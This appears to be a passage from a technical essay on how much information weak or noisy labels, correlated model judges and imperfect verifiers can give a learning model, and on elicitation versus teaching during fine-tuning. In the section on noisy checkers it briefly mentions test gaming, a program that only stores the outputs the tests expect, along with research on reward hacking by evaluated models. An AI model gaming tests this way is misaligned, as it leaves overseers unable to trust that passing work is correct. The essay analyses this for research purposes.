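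A conditional version of the theorem is always finite. Imagine n pairs of examples, with a coin toss to decide which member of each pair goes into the training sample. In place of I(sample;weights), this version uses the information that the weights give about the tosses to someone who already knows all 2n examples. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is

expected gap ≤ √(2 · I(tosses;weights | examples) / n).

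The n tosses contain only n ln 2 nats in total, so the bound is finite. But if the weights reveal every toss, the bound is √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18, which is again too large to be useful because it exceeds the largest possible gap.

Newer versions tighten the conditional bound by using less information than the full weights contain. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (Lu, Frey and colleagues, 2026) considers in turn the network's predictions on the paired examples, its losses on them, and the difference in loss within each pair. Each is computed from the one before, so by the data processing inequality it reveals no more about the tosses. The paper also derives many of the earlier bounds from one general construction.

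Another remedy, from Partohaghighi's *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026), is to add noise to the weights only in the proof. This makes the information manageable without changing the network's training, but the resulting bound has an extra term for how much such noise would change the loss.

### What changes with weak labels

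Xu and Raginsky define the loss on new examples using the same distribution that produced the training sample. In weak supervision, that distribution pairs each input with the supervisor's label. For a given supervisor, the theorem therefore limits how much worse the student predicts the supervisor's labels on new inputs than on the training inputs, but it does not limit how often the student is wrong.

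Suppose a task has two possible answers, and a student disagrees with 4% of its weak labels after training. If its weights hold 50 nats about 1,000 labelled examples, the theorem limits its average rate of disagreement with the supervisor on new inputs to just under 20%. Suppose also that the supervisor is wrong on 20% of inputs and the student disagrees with it at close to that limit. Wherever the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. The student is therefore almost perfect if all the disagreements fall on the supervisor's mistakes, but wrong almost 40% of the time if they all fall on labels the supervisor got right. The guarantee is the same in both cases. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would have no gap and an error rate of exactly 20%.

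Information learned in pretraining does not count towards the 50 nats if the pretraining data are independent of the labelled sample, because only what the weights learned about that sample counts. The theorem is therefore compatible with a student that knows a great deal, but it does not take that knowledge into account.

A bound on error against the true labels needs some measure of how far the training labels are from the true ones. Bouyahia and colleagues faced a similar problem with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, such as rotated images. Their bound includes a separate term for the difference between the original and altered distributions. A bound for weak labels would need a similar term, and reducing the weights' information about the sample would not make that term smaller.

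Li and He (2026), in *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation*, derive a bound that does connect a student to the true labels. In their setting a teacher learns from real data and then labels the same inputs for a student. They define the student's gap as its loss on new examples with true labels, minus its loss on the teacher's labels it trained on. Their main result is

student's gap ≤ teacher's gap + σ√(2K),

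where σ now limits how much the teacher's gap varies around its average. K is the relative entropy between two joint distributions, one of the teacher's labels with the student trained on them, the other of the real data with the teacher trained on those. By the chain rule K is the sum of a dataset shift, which measures how the teacher's labels differ from real ones, and an algorithm shift, which measures how the student's training differs from the teacher's.

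Li and He note that with a weak supervisor, the dataset shift may grow in proportion to n, while σ² typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If it does, the penalty σ√(2K) settles at a constant, and collecting more weak labels does not remove it. For tasks with one correct answer per input, a wrong label has zero probability in the real data, so if the supervisor ever gives one, the relative entropy is infinite and the bound is vacuous. Li and He's worked example avoids this because its true labels contain random noise, which makes every label possible.

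The algorithm shift is large when the student learns very differently from its teacher, as a large pretrained model would with a small teacher. Li and He's student is usually simpler than its teacher, and in their worked example it is a restricted approximation of the teacher. Li and He also prove a lower bound, which implies that a student can have a much smaller gap than a poorly generalizing teacher only if K is large. But a large K also weakens the upper bound, so their theorems allow a student to generalize better than its teacher but don't guarantee it.

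## How much a set of imperfect labels can carry

The value of weak labels to a student depends on how much information about the target survives their errors. This differs from the supervisor's accuracy, which is the share of its labels that are correct. A noisy copy of a fair bit carries 1 − h(δ) bits of information, where δ is the error rate, and the formula gives the same result for δ and 1 − δ. Labels that are wrong 30% of the time and labels that are wrong 70% of the time therefore both carry 0.119 bits. In the extreme case, a supervisor that is always wrong has zero accuracy but provides full information. Angluin and Laird (1988) note in *Learning From Noisy Examples* that an error rate of one half destroys all information about the rule, while a higher rate leaves information that points equally well to the rule's opposite.

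To use reversed labels, a student has to know that they are reversed. Suppose a supervisor is equally likely to be always right or always wrong on yes-or-no questions, and the student doesn't know which. A single label then carries no information about the answer to its question. But the labels for a hundred unrelated questions together carry 99 of the 100 bits in the answers, because a student who learned one answer from another source could work out the rest from the labels.

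High accuracy does not guarantee information either. If 10% of cases are positive, a supervisor that labels every case negative is right 90% of the time, but its labels carry no information. A supervisor that reverses the correct answer at random 20% of the time is only 80% accurate, but each of its labels carries an average of 0.105 of the 0.469 bits in the correct answer.

### Counting labels when errors are independent

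Let the target T be one of 1,024 equally likely labelling rules, so H(T) = 10 bits. With error-free labels, ten yes-or-no labels could identify the rule if each one ruled out half of the remaining candidates. If labels are wrong 30% of the time, with errors independent of each other and of the rule, each label carries at most 0.119 bits about the rule. Together, n such labels carry at most 0.119n bits, so identifying the rule takes at least about 10/0.119 ≈ 84 labels.

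*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) applies this argument to group testing, where each test shows whether a batch of items contains a defective one. For one defective item among 1,024 and a 30% error rate, its bound gives essentially the same number. The bound also holds if the tester uses earlier results to choose later batches.

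Eighty-four is a minimum, and it assumes that every question is as informative as possible. Angluin and Laird asked how many labels are enough when the inputs arrive at random. Their student picks whichever rule on a list of N disagrees with the fewest labels. With error rate δ below one half, the chosen rule is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs, except with probability α, if the number of labels is at least

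2 ln(2N/α) / (ε²(1 − 2δ)²).

The method works because random errors count against every rule alike. At δ = 0.3, the correct rule disagrees with 30% of the labels in the long run. A rule that is wrong on 10% of inputs disagrees with 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 34%, and with enough labels the difference becomes detectable. For 1,024 rules, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the formula gives about 13,300 labels, compared with about 100 for a similar guarantee with error-free labels. The student then has at most 10% error after learning from a supervisor with 30% error. It has used only the labels and the list of candidate rules, and the data processing inequality still holds.

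The factor 1/(1 − 2δ)² reflects how many more labels are needed because of the noise. It is 6.25 at a 30% error rate and 100 at 45%, and grows without limit as the labels approach random guessing. It is also the reciprocal of the contraction coefficient for a randomly flipped bit. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) uses the strong data processing inequality to prove lower bounds that apply to every method of learning from corrupted labels. It also finds that noise that can be undone changes the constants in the guarantees but not the rate of learning.

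A large neural network can fit scattered label errors that a short list of rules cannot. In *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback–truth gap*, Schonfeld and Wisnia (2026) trained networks on tables of data with 40% label noise. Accuracy on the noisy training labels rose faster than accuracy on held-out examples, and the gap kept growing as the networks memorized the errors. With clean labels, the gap disappeared. Memorization may damage a network's hidden layers less than its outputs. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) compared image classifiers by checking which images each layer places close together. In large networks, moderate label noise left the hidden layers about as informative as clean labels did, and most of the information loss occurred in the last layer.

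### From missing bits to a minimum error rate

Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s, converts missing information into errors. If Z is the student's choice among M rules and P is the probability that this choice is wrong, then

H(T | Z) ≤ h(P) + P log₂(M − 1).

Scarlett and Cevher explain the right-hand side by dividing the uncertainty about the correct rule into two parts. Learning whether the student chose correctly resolves at most h(P) bits of uncertainty. If the choice was wrong, which happens a fraction P of the time, learning which of the other M − 1 rules is correct resolves at most log₂(M − 1) more.

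The data processing inequality implies that the student's remaining uncertainty about the rule, H(T | Z), is at least H(T) − I(T;L), the number of bits missing from the labels. Forty labels with a 30% error rate carry at most 4.75 of the 10 bits needed to identify the rule, so at least 5.25 are missing. By Fano's inequality, the student's probability P of choosing the wrong rule is therefore at least 42%, whatever its size or training method, provided it has no other source of information about the rule.

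A student that chooses the wrong rule may still make few mistakes, because two rules may differ on only a few inputs. Scarlett and Cevher also give a version of the inequality for approximate answers. If any of 32 similar rules is acceptable, the student needs only log₂(1,024/32) = 5 bits, and the minimum falls from about 84 labels to about 42.

For a single yes-or-no question with a fair prior, Fano's inequality becomes I(T;Z) ≥ 1 − h(P). One label that is wrong 30% of the time carries 0.119 bits, so a student with no other information must be wrong at least 30% of the time. The naive argument is correct in this case, and the student cannot beat the supervisor. It can only do so when several labels give information about the same answer, or when it has information from elsewhere.

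### Why averaging works

The simplest way to combine labels is a majority vote. With nine independent labels on one question, each wrong 30% of the time, the majority is wrong when at least five are:

Σ (from k = 5 to 9) C(9,k) · 0.3ᵏ · 0.7⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.099.

The vote cuts the error rate from 30% to about 10%. This is an example of the theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), is that if voters are independent and equally likely to be right, with a probability above one half, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 1.

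The nine labels together carry about 0.64 bits of information about the answer, and taking a majority vote adds none. The majority verdict carries only about 0.53 bits because it discards the margin, and a 9–0 vote is much better evidence than a 5–4 vote. The vote still improves accuracy by combining information spread thinly over nine labels into one answer. Angluin and Laird's student does something similar across different inputs, since each label on an input where the rules on its list disagree counts as a vote for some rules and against others.

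Some current language-model training relies on the same effect. The model writes several answers to a problem, an automatic checker such as a set of unit tests passes or fails each one, and training makes the passing answers more probable. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse what happens when the checker makes mistakes. In their simplified model, the direction of learning depends only on the sign of

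J = 1 − (share of wrong answers that pass) − (share of right answers that fail).

If J is positive, training eliminates wrong answers, and the noise affects only how long that takes. If J is zero, the verdicts carry no information and the model does not systematically improve. If J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. A checker with J = −1 carries as much information as a perfect one, but a model trained to follow its verdicts learns the wrong answers. When Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python code with artificial noise, its accuracy rose or fell with the sign of J, as predicted. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such noise, also finds that J scales the training signal.

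*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports how well models did on unit tests after training on corrupted verdicts. The best average score in a run was 0.892 when 5% of right answers were marked wrong and 5% of wrong answers were marked right. It was 0.869 with both rates at 30%, and 0.781 with both at 50%. At 50% the verdicts carried no information, so that score must have come from something else, such as pretraining.

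These results assume that every wrong answer is equally likely to pass. If one kind always passes, such as a program that only stores the outputs the tests expect, more training will not remove it.

### Errors that every label shares

If all the labels L come from one fixed model W, and T is the rule to be learned, then T → W → L is a Markov chain and I(T;L) ≤ I(T;W), however many labels the developer collects. Suppose the supervisor has only 6 of the 10 bits needed to identify the rule. Its labels cannot supply the other four, so by Fano's inequality, a student with no other source of information will choose the wrong rule at least 31% of the time.

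Asking a model the same question again adds no information if it always gives the same answer. If its answers are sampled at random, repetition adds information at first, because it shows how much probability the model assigns to each answer. But the most common answer among the samples soon settles on the model's most probable one. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that the accuracy of choosing the most common answer converges to the fraction of questions on which the model's most probable answer is correct.

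A jury that has heard misleading evidence is in the same position. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) replaces Condorcet's independent voters with jurors who all see one body of evidence. The truth affects the votes only through that evidence, so the votes can reveal no more about the truth than the evidence does. As the jury grows, the majority's chance of being right converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that this can happen even if the jurors don't influence each other, because a common cause is enough to make their errors coincide.

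Suppose nine labellers are each wrong 30% of the time, as before, but 20% of questions mislead all of them. On the other questions, each errs independently 12.5% of the time. The majority is now wrong about 20% of the time instead of 10%. Nearly all of these errors are on the misleading questions, so adding labellers with the same weakness would barely help.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate a similar floor for a more gradual kind of sharing. Each model's performance on a question depends partly on a difficulty that all the models share and partly on its own luck, with ρ as the correlation between models. With unlimited models the luck averages out, but the shared difficulty remains. Even the best possible way of combining the answers has an error rate of

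Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) / √ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. On medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues estimated an average ρ of 0.55 among twelve language models. If each model were wrong 30% of the time, this correlation would put the floor at about 24%.

Measurements on real models show heavy sharing. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The models were wrong between 28% and 36% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula for the number of independent votes worth as much as k correlated ones gives

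k / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 for k = 9.

As k grows, this number never exceeds about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, almost the same as the best single model, whereas independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, but if their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the truth, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the same pattern appears on questions with fixed answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

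### When several supervisors help

With k different supervisors, the limit rises to I(T;W₁,…,Wₖ), the information they jointly provide about T. By the chain rule, each new supervisor adds only what the others do not already supply. A majority vote can correct systematic errors if the supervisors make them on different questions. If three supervisors each always fail on 30% of questions, and no two fail on the same question, at least two are right on every question and the majority is never wrong. If their errors were independent at the same rate, the majority would be wrong 21.6% of the time.

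Overlapping errors can even be useful to someone who knows how they are related, although a plain majority vote cannot use that relationship. Turkmen and colleagues show that, other things being equal, a model adds more information if its errors can be predicted from those of the models already chosen, because the pattern helps reveal which answers are wrong.

In practice, supervisors that fail differently are hard to find. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A developer who replaces weak supervisors with more accurate ones may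 therefore find that their errors are less independent.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two effects. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two models that each accept 20% of false claims, with ρ = 0.36, will both accept 9.8% of them. Replacing one with a model from another family might reduce ρ to 0.26, which would lower that share to 8.2%. But if the replacement accepts 25% of false claims, the share is 9.5%, and most of the gain is lost. Gorbett and colleagues found roughly that reduction in correlation when they paired 15 models across families instead of within them. The rate of shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models' internal states, and rose from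 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

Choosing models for both accuracy and diversity works better than choosing for accuracy alone, though the gains are small. On the medical questions, five models that Turkmen and colleagues selected for their joint information had an error rate of 16.3%, against 17.0% for the most accurate models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared diverse groups of models with less diverse groups of similar ability. On all ten benchmarks, the diverse groups' majority votes gave fewer wrong answers, with differences of 0.2 to 4.3 per hundred questions.

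Agreement among supervisors cannot show whether they share an error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that averaging does not remove an error common to all judges and that their disagreements do not reveal it, so detecting it requires an outside reference or further assumptions. Gorbett and colleagues used logic as a reference by presenting each claim together with its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". Two models that accept both statements must share an error, but this check cannot distinguish two models that consistently accept only the false statement from two that are right. Human labellers can also share misconceptions, and human feedback has its own capacity limits.

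### What the limit applies to

The data processing inequality caps the total information about the target in the labels, but it does not limit the student to the supervisor's accuracy. Suppose that each of the 1,024 candidate rules marks a different 30% of inputs as positive, and compare two supervisors that are both right 70% of the time. One reverses the correct answer on a random 30% of inputs. With enough inputs, its labels almost certainly identify the rule, and I(T;W) is close to the full 10 bits. A student that knows the list of rules can then learn the right one and make no mistakes. The other supervisor labels every input negative whichever rule is correct, so its labels carry no information about the target. A student that learns to be right more than 70% of the time must have got its information from somewhere else.

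## What the learner already knows

For a pretrained student, that other source is its prior knowledge P. The student's ceiling is therefore what P supplies plus what the labels L add to it:

I(T;Z) ≤ I(T;P) + I(T;L | P).

Suppose pretraining eliminates all but eight of the 1,024 equally likely rules in the earlier example. The student then starts with 7 of the 10 bits it needs. The supervisor correctly labels three inputs, chosen so that each label halves the remaining list, from eight rules to four, then two, then one. These labels supply the missing 3 bits. Without pretraining, the same three labels would leave the student with at least 7 bits of uncertainty, as much as a choice among 128 equally likely rules.

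The supervisor in this example may have only the answers to those three questions. Then I(T;W) = 3, but the student ends with I(T;Z) = 10. The data processing inequality still holds, because the student's other 7 bits never passed through the supervisor.

The three inputs have to be well chosen, since a label on an input where all eight rules agree adds nothing. If inputs arrive at random and each rule is equally likely to give either answer, the student needs about 4.2 correct labels on average, compared with 11.3 without pretraining. If 30% of the labels are wrong, pretraining lowers the minimum from about 84 labels to about 25. The number guaranteed to be enough by Angluin and Laird's formula falls proportionally less, from about 13,300 to 7,200, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of rules plus a fixed allowance for confidence.

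### When labels are worth more to an informed student

Prior knowledge can also make labels more informative than they are alone. Let A be today's blood pressure reading for a patient and B yesterday's, each equally likely to be high or low and independent of the other. The target T = A xor B is whether the reading changed. The supervisor's label L is A, and the student's prior knowledge P is B. As in Tulsiani's three-bit example, I(T;L) and I(T;P) are both zero, while I(T;L | P) = 1 bit. If the label is wrong 10% of the time, it still adds 0.531 bits for this student and nothing for a student that doesn't know B.

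Expanding I(L;T,P) in two ways with the chain rule shows when this happens:

I(T;L | P) − I(T;L) = I(L;P | T) − I(L;P).

If the labels and the prior knowledge are independent once the target is fixed, I(L;P | T) is zero, and prior knowledge can only reduce the value of the labels or leave it unchanged. This was the case for the two noisy copies of one bit, whose information overlapped. Labels gain value when the student knows something about how they relate to the target. For example, suppose a supervisor is equally likely to be always right or always wrong. A student that knows which gets a full bit from every label on a fair yes-or-no question.

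The inputs also provide information about the target, although the argument so far has assumed they don't. Suppose a collection of reviews falls into two clusters, one entirely positive and the other entirely negative. The student can find the clusters from unlabelled reviews, and a single correct label then determines the answer for every review. If U is the unlabelled inputs, the ceiling becomes I(T;P,U) + I(T;L | P,U).

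### Counting the bits that training adds

These terms are hard to measure directly because nobody can list the rules that pretraining leaves open in a real language model. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) measures a related quantity, the number of bits from the training labels that improve the model's predictions on new examples.

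Donoway and colleagues use prequential coding, which compresses a sequence by predicting each item from the ones before it. If a model gives probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A yes-or-no label takes 1 bit when the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and about 0.15 bits at 0.9. To explain the total number of bits, they describe two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has the inputs and their labels, and Bob has only the inputs. Both start with the same pretrained model and agree on every detail of the training procedure.

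1. Alice and Bob run their copies of the model on the next input and get the same probabilities for its label.
2. Alice uses those probabilities to encode the correct label, and sends it.
3. Bob uses the same probabilities to decode it.
4. Both train their copies on the label, so the two models remain identical.

After the last label Bob has Alice's trained model, although Alice never sent any of its weights. If the procedure calls for more passes over the data, Bob can make them without further messages. The total number of bits sent is the prequential description length,

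MDL = Σ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where pᵢ₋₁ is the model's prediction after training on the first i − 1 examples. The excess description length subtracts what n new labels would still cost with the finished model:

EDL = MDL − n × (average test loss in bits).

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 yes-or-no labels, needing 1 bit per label at the start and 0.2 at the end. If the rate drops to 0.2 after ten labels, Alice sends 10 + 990 × 0.2 = 208 bits. The finished model would need 200 bits for a thousand new labels, so the EDL is 8 bits. If the rate stays at 1 bit for 500 labels and then drops to 0.2, Alice sends 600 bits and the EDL is 400. The two models start and finish with the same accuracy, but the second absorbs fifty times as much information during training. Donoway and colleagues associate a small EDL, relative to the improvement, with elicitation (bringing out an ability the model already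 has) and a large one with teaching.

EDL differs from mutual information with the target in two ways. It depends on the training algorithm, since a poorly chosen learning rate can make the student learn the same thing more slowly. It also measures prediction of whatever labels the test uses, so if a weak supervisor labels both the training and the test examples, EDL counts everything the student learned about the supervisor's labelling, including its systematic mistakes.

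### What elicitation and teaching should look like

Donoway and colleagues use simplified models to work out what EDL should be. A network can memorize random labels, but its predictions on new examples do not improve, and the expected EDL is zero.

Another account treats elicitation as choosing among answers that the pretrained model can already produce. A model asked for 2 + 2 might answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example may be enough to show which kind of answer is right. If eight possible rules each give a different answer to the same question, one answer identifies the rule and carries 3 bits.

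Donoway and colleagues also state that a label's mutual information with the rule can exceed the label's own entropy. This is a mistake, because mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either variable. Suppose only one of the eight rules answers "yes". A "yes" then identifies the rule and provides 3 bits, but it comes up only one time in eight. A "no" provides 0.19 bits, so the average is 0.54 bits. A training example can carry many bits if its answer is a long text, but a yes-or-no label cannot average more than one bit.

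For teaching, imagine a task made up of K separate concepts, each of which the model learns from the first example that contains it. Knowing a concept saves Δ bits on every later example of it. After n examples, the expected EDL is approximately

KΔ[1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)].

With 100 concepts and Δ = 1, the EDL per example is about 0.05 bits after 10 examples, 0.30 after 179 and 0.10 after 1,000. It is low at first because a model that knows only a few concepts does little better on the test, and it falls later because most new examples repeat what the model has already learned. In elicitation, by contrast, Donoway and colleagues expect the EDL per example to fall from the start.

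This difference is harder to see in real tasks. A model may quickly learn the required answer format, such as beginning with "The answer is", and so absorb a burst of information early on that is unrelated to the skill. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself. Rare skills also contribute little to the average. A rule that saves 1 bit on 5% of inputs saves only 0.05 bits per example.

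### Experiments with very small updates

Another way to limit what training can add is to restrict how many parameters it may change. The trained student is the pretrained model plus an update, so its information about the target is at most I(T;P) plus the number of bits the update can store.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) trains small random selections of a model's parameters and leaves the rest fixed. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 16 bits per parameter, 100 parameters store at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes. Recovered performance followed a logistic curve as the number of trained parameters increased, across model sizes, model families and types of task.

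In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained just 13 numbers to adapt Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model of about 7.6 billion parameters. Fixed random matrices spread the effect of these numbers across the network's layers. The whole update took 26 bytes, or 208 bits. They used reinforcement learning, with rewards based on whether the model's own solutions were right or wrong. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems, rose from 76% to 91%, and reached 95% with 120 trained parameters. Fine-tuning on written solutions raised accuracy only to 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

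Morris and colleagues attribute this difference to the kind of information in the training data. A written solution includes many details unrelated to its correctness, and fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce them all. In reinforcement learning, the model's own solutions provide no useful signal until they are marked right or wrong, and each mark carries at most one bit. Four solutions to each of 7,500 problems, repeated over three passes, give at most 90,000 bits, of which the model could store at most 208.

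The size of the gain depends on the setup. In experiments with harder training problems, Morris and colleagues report that training 13 parameters raised the GSM8K score from an untrained baseline of 88.2% to 91.8%. The same update raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning. Qwen's pretraining data may also have included similar problems, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to perform equally well.

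Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had the necessary knowledge and learned mainly a style, such as writing longer solutions. The update's small size, 26 bytes, supports this but doesn't prove it, because new knowledge can also be small. A ten-digit telephone number is about 33 bits and could in principle fit into three 16-bit parameters, even if it appeared nowhere in the pretraining text. But 26 bytes can hold very little of a general method for solving word problems.

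Changing what a model knows beforehand is a more direct test. Donoway and colleagues preview an experiment in which they first taught models a related skill, multiplication written with operators, and then trained them on the target task. This changed the pattern from teaching to elicitation and reduced the information needed by a factor of about 10 to 100. In the same series, small updates began to fall behind full fine-tuning at around 0.01 to 0.1 absorbed bits per trained parameter for elicitation, and above 1 bit for teaching. When the labels were randomly permuted, the EDL fell to nearly zero.

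*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) reports the same contrast on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and in many cases a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large part of a model's maximum performance. Its controlled experiments link these patterns causally to prior knowledge. Without such experiments, the distinction between elicitation and teaching could become circular, with "elicited" meaning only "learned from few bits".

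### Elicitation without a supervisor

If a few bits are enough, a developer may be able to do without the supervisor's labels altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had pretrained models label questions themselves and then fine-tuned them on those labels. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

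score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions.

Mutual predictability is the sum of the log-probabilities the model assigns to each label after seeing all the others as examples. The sum is high when the labels follow a single concept that the model recognizes. It can also be high if every label is the same, so the score subtracts the number of contradictions, such as labeling response A better than B and also B better than A. The number α sets the balance between mutual predictability and the penalty for contradictions.

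The search typically starts with eight random labels. At each step it picks a question, assigns the label that is most probable under the model given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck with a poor early choice, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, though less often as the search goes on.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the models' own labels. Accuracy at checking mathematics solutions was 77.0%, compared with 78.1% after fine-tuning on correct labels. For recognizing common misconceptions, accuracy was 90.9% with the models' own labels and 92.0% with correct ones. For judging which of two responses is more helpful and harmless, it was 68.0% with the models' own labels and 65.5% with labels from human annotators.

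The model's advantage over people was largest at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, a task humans do badly. Human annotators were right 60% of the time on the test examples, while the model reached 80% without their labels. On the 48 examples meant for prompting the model, the annotators were right only 53.8% of the time. If their errors were random, each of those labels would carry about 0.004 bits of information, and all 48 together about 0.2 bits.

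Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model (a model that scores responses) built from 5,000 comparisons that Claude itself had labelled. On average, this assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

None of this violates the inequality, because without outside labels the upper bound is still I(T;P,U), plus whatever the task description and the consistency rules add. In an experiment designed to fail, Wen and colleagues imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked a model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing. Nothing in the model's pretraining or in the poems revealed this person's taste, so only an outside source could have supplied it.

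*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of such methods. It treats coherence as compressibility, so the most coherent labels are those the pretrained model can describe in the fewest bits. Labelling this way improves accuracy when the pretrained model's predictions closely approximate the process that generated the data. The paper calls the whole pipeline semi-supervised because it uses both pretraining and unlabelled questions.

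A coherent set of labels can still follow the wrong concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that conspicuous features unrelated to truth misled all the methods it studied. Unbalanced data sometimes misled them too, and the methods were often overconfident on questions of value. The paper concludes that earlier tests on tidy datasets may have been too optimistic. A developer without correct labels to compare against might not notice such failures.

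### Using weak labels to pick out a concept

A few weak labels can help the student find the right concept. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) models a pretrained student as a mixture of K concepts. Each concept k has its own way of answering and a prior weight αₖ. The supervisor answers according to the right concept, but its answers are either noisy or systematically biased.

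Their example is teaching a strong model to talk like a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the small model Falcon-7B answers in pirate style but names the wrong actor, John Wayne. GPT-3.5 can correctly name Paul Newman but doesn't talk like a pirate by default. The developer wants to combine the weak model's style with the strong model's factual knowledge.

Somerstep and colleagues prove that ordinary fine-tuning cannot fully separate the two when the supervisor is biased. In their linear model, a number η sets how strongly training pulls the student back towards its original behaviour, and the student's expected error is at least

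(supervisor's squared bias)/(1 + η)² + η²(original model's squared bias)/(1 + η)²,

plus a further term that is never negative. With η = 0, the student inherits the supervisor's whole bias. As η grows, the error approaches the original model's, which comes from mixing in the wrong concepts. If both squared biases are 1, η = 1 gives an error of at least 0.5, and no value of η removes it.

Their alternative is to put some of the weak examples in the strong model's prompt and have it answer the remaining questions again. The developer then trains the strong model on these refined answers. If the strong model treats the examples as independent evidence about the concept, the part of the error that comes from choosing the wrong concept is bounded by a quantity proportional to

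Σ (αₖ/αₖ*) e^(−mρ), summed over the wrong concepts k,

where k* is the right concept, m is the number of weak examples in the prompt and ρ measures how informative each one is. This error shrinks exponentially with m even though the examples contain mistakes, because the student uses them only to identify the concept. That takes at most log₂ K bits, or 3 bits for eight concepts. For a biased supervisor, ρ is proportional to the square of the overlap between its answers and the right concept, so halving the overlap quadruples the number of examples needed. If the overlap is zero, more examples do not help.

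Somerstep and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-4o grading content and style out of ten. On questions about common misconceptions, with Llama 2 7B as the supervisor, refinement gave scores of 7.33 for content and 7.99 for pirate style. Training GPT-3.5 on the weak answers and then GPT-4o-mini on GPT-3.5's answers gave a slightly higher style score, 8.42, but a content score of only 3.79. In mathematics, refinement improved GPT-3.5, whereas training directly on weak answers often made it worse. The gains for GPT-4o-mini were limited.

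Somerstep and colleagues argue that a student should have to outperform both its supervisor and itself before training on the weak labels, and they object that Burns and colleagues compare it only with the supervisor. In terms of the bound, a student with a large I(T;P) can be better than its supervisor even if the labels add nothing or do harm. Comparing the student before and after training shows whether the weak labels helped.

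### Selection or new knowledge

A sceptic can accept all these results and still argue that training selected knowledge the learner already had rather than transferring new knowledge. *LittleLearner* (2026) supports this argument with a language model pretrained only on material from kindergarten to fifth grade. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning greatly improved the model's mathematics at that level. Beyond fifth grade, it improved only modestly, and much less than a comparison model pretrained on unfiltered text. Including harder material in the later training made no difference within the training budgets tested, and neither did putting examples in the prompt. A larger budget might have taught the skills missing from pretraining, but the usual amount of training did not.

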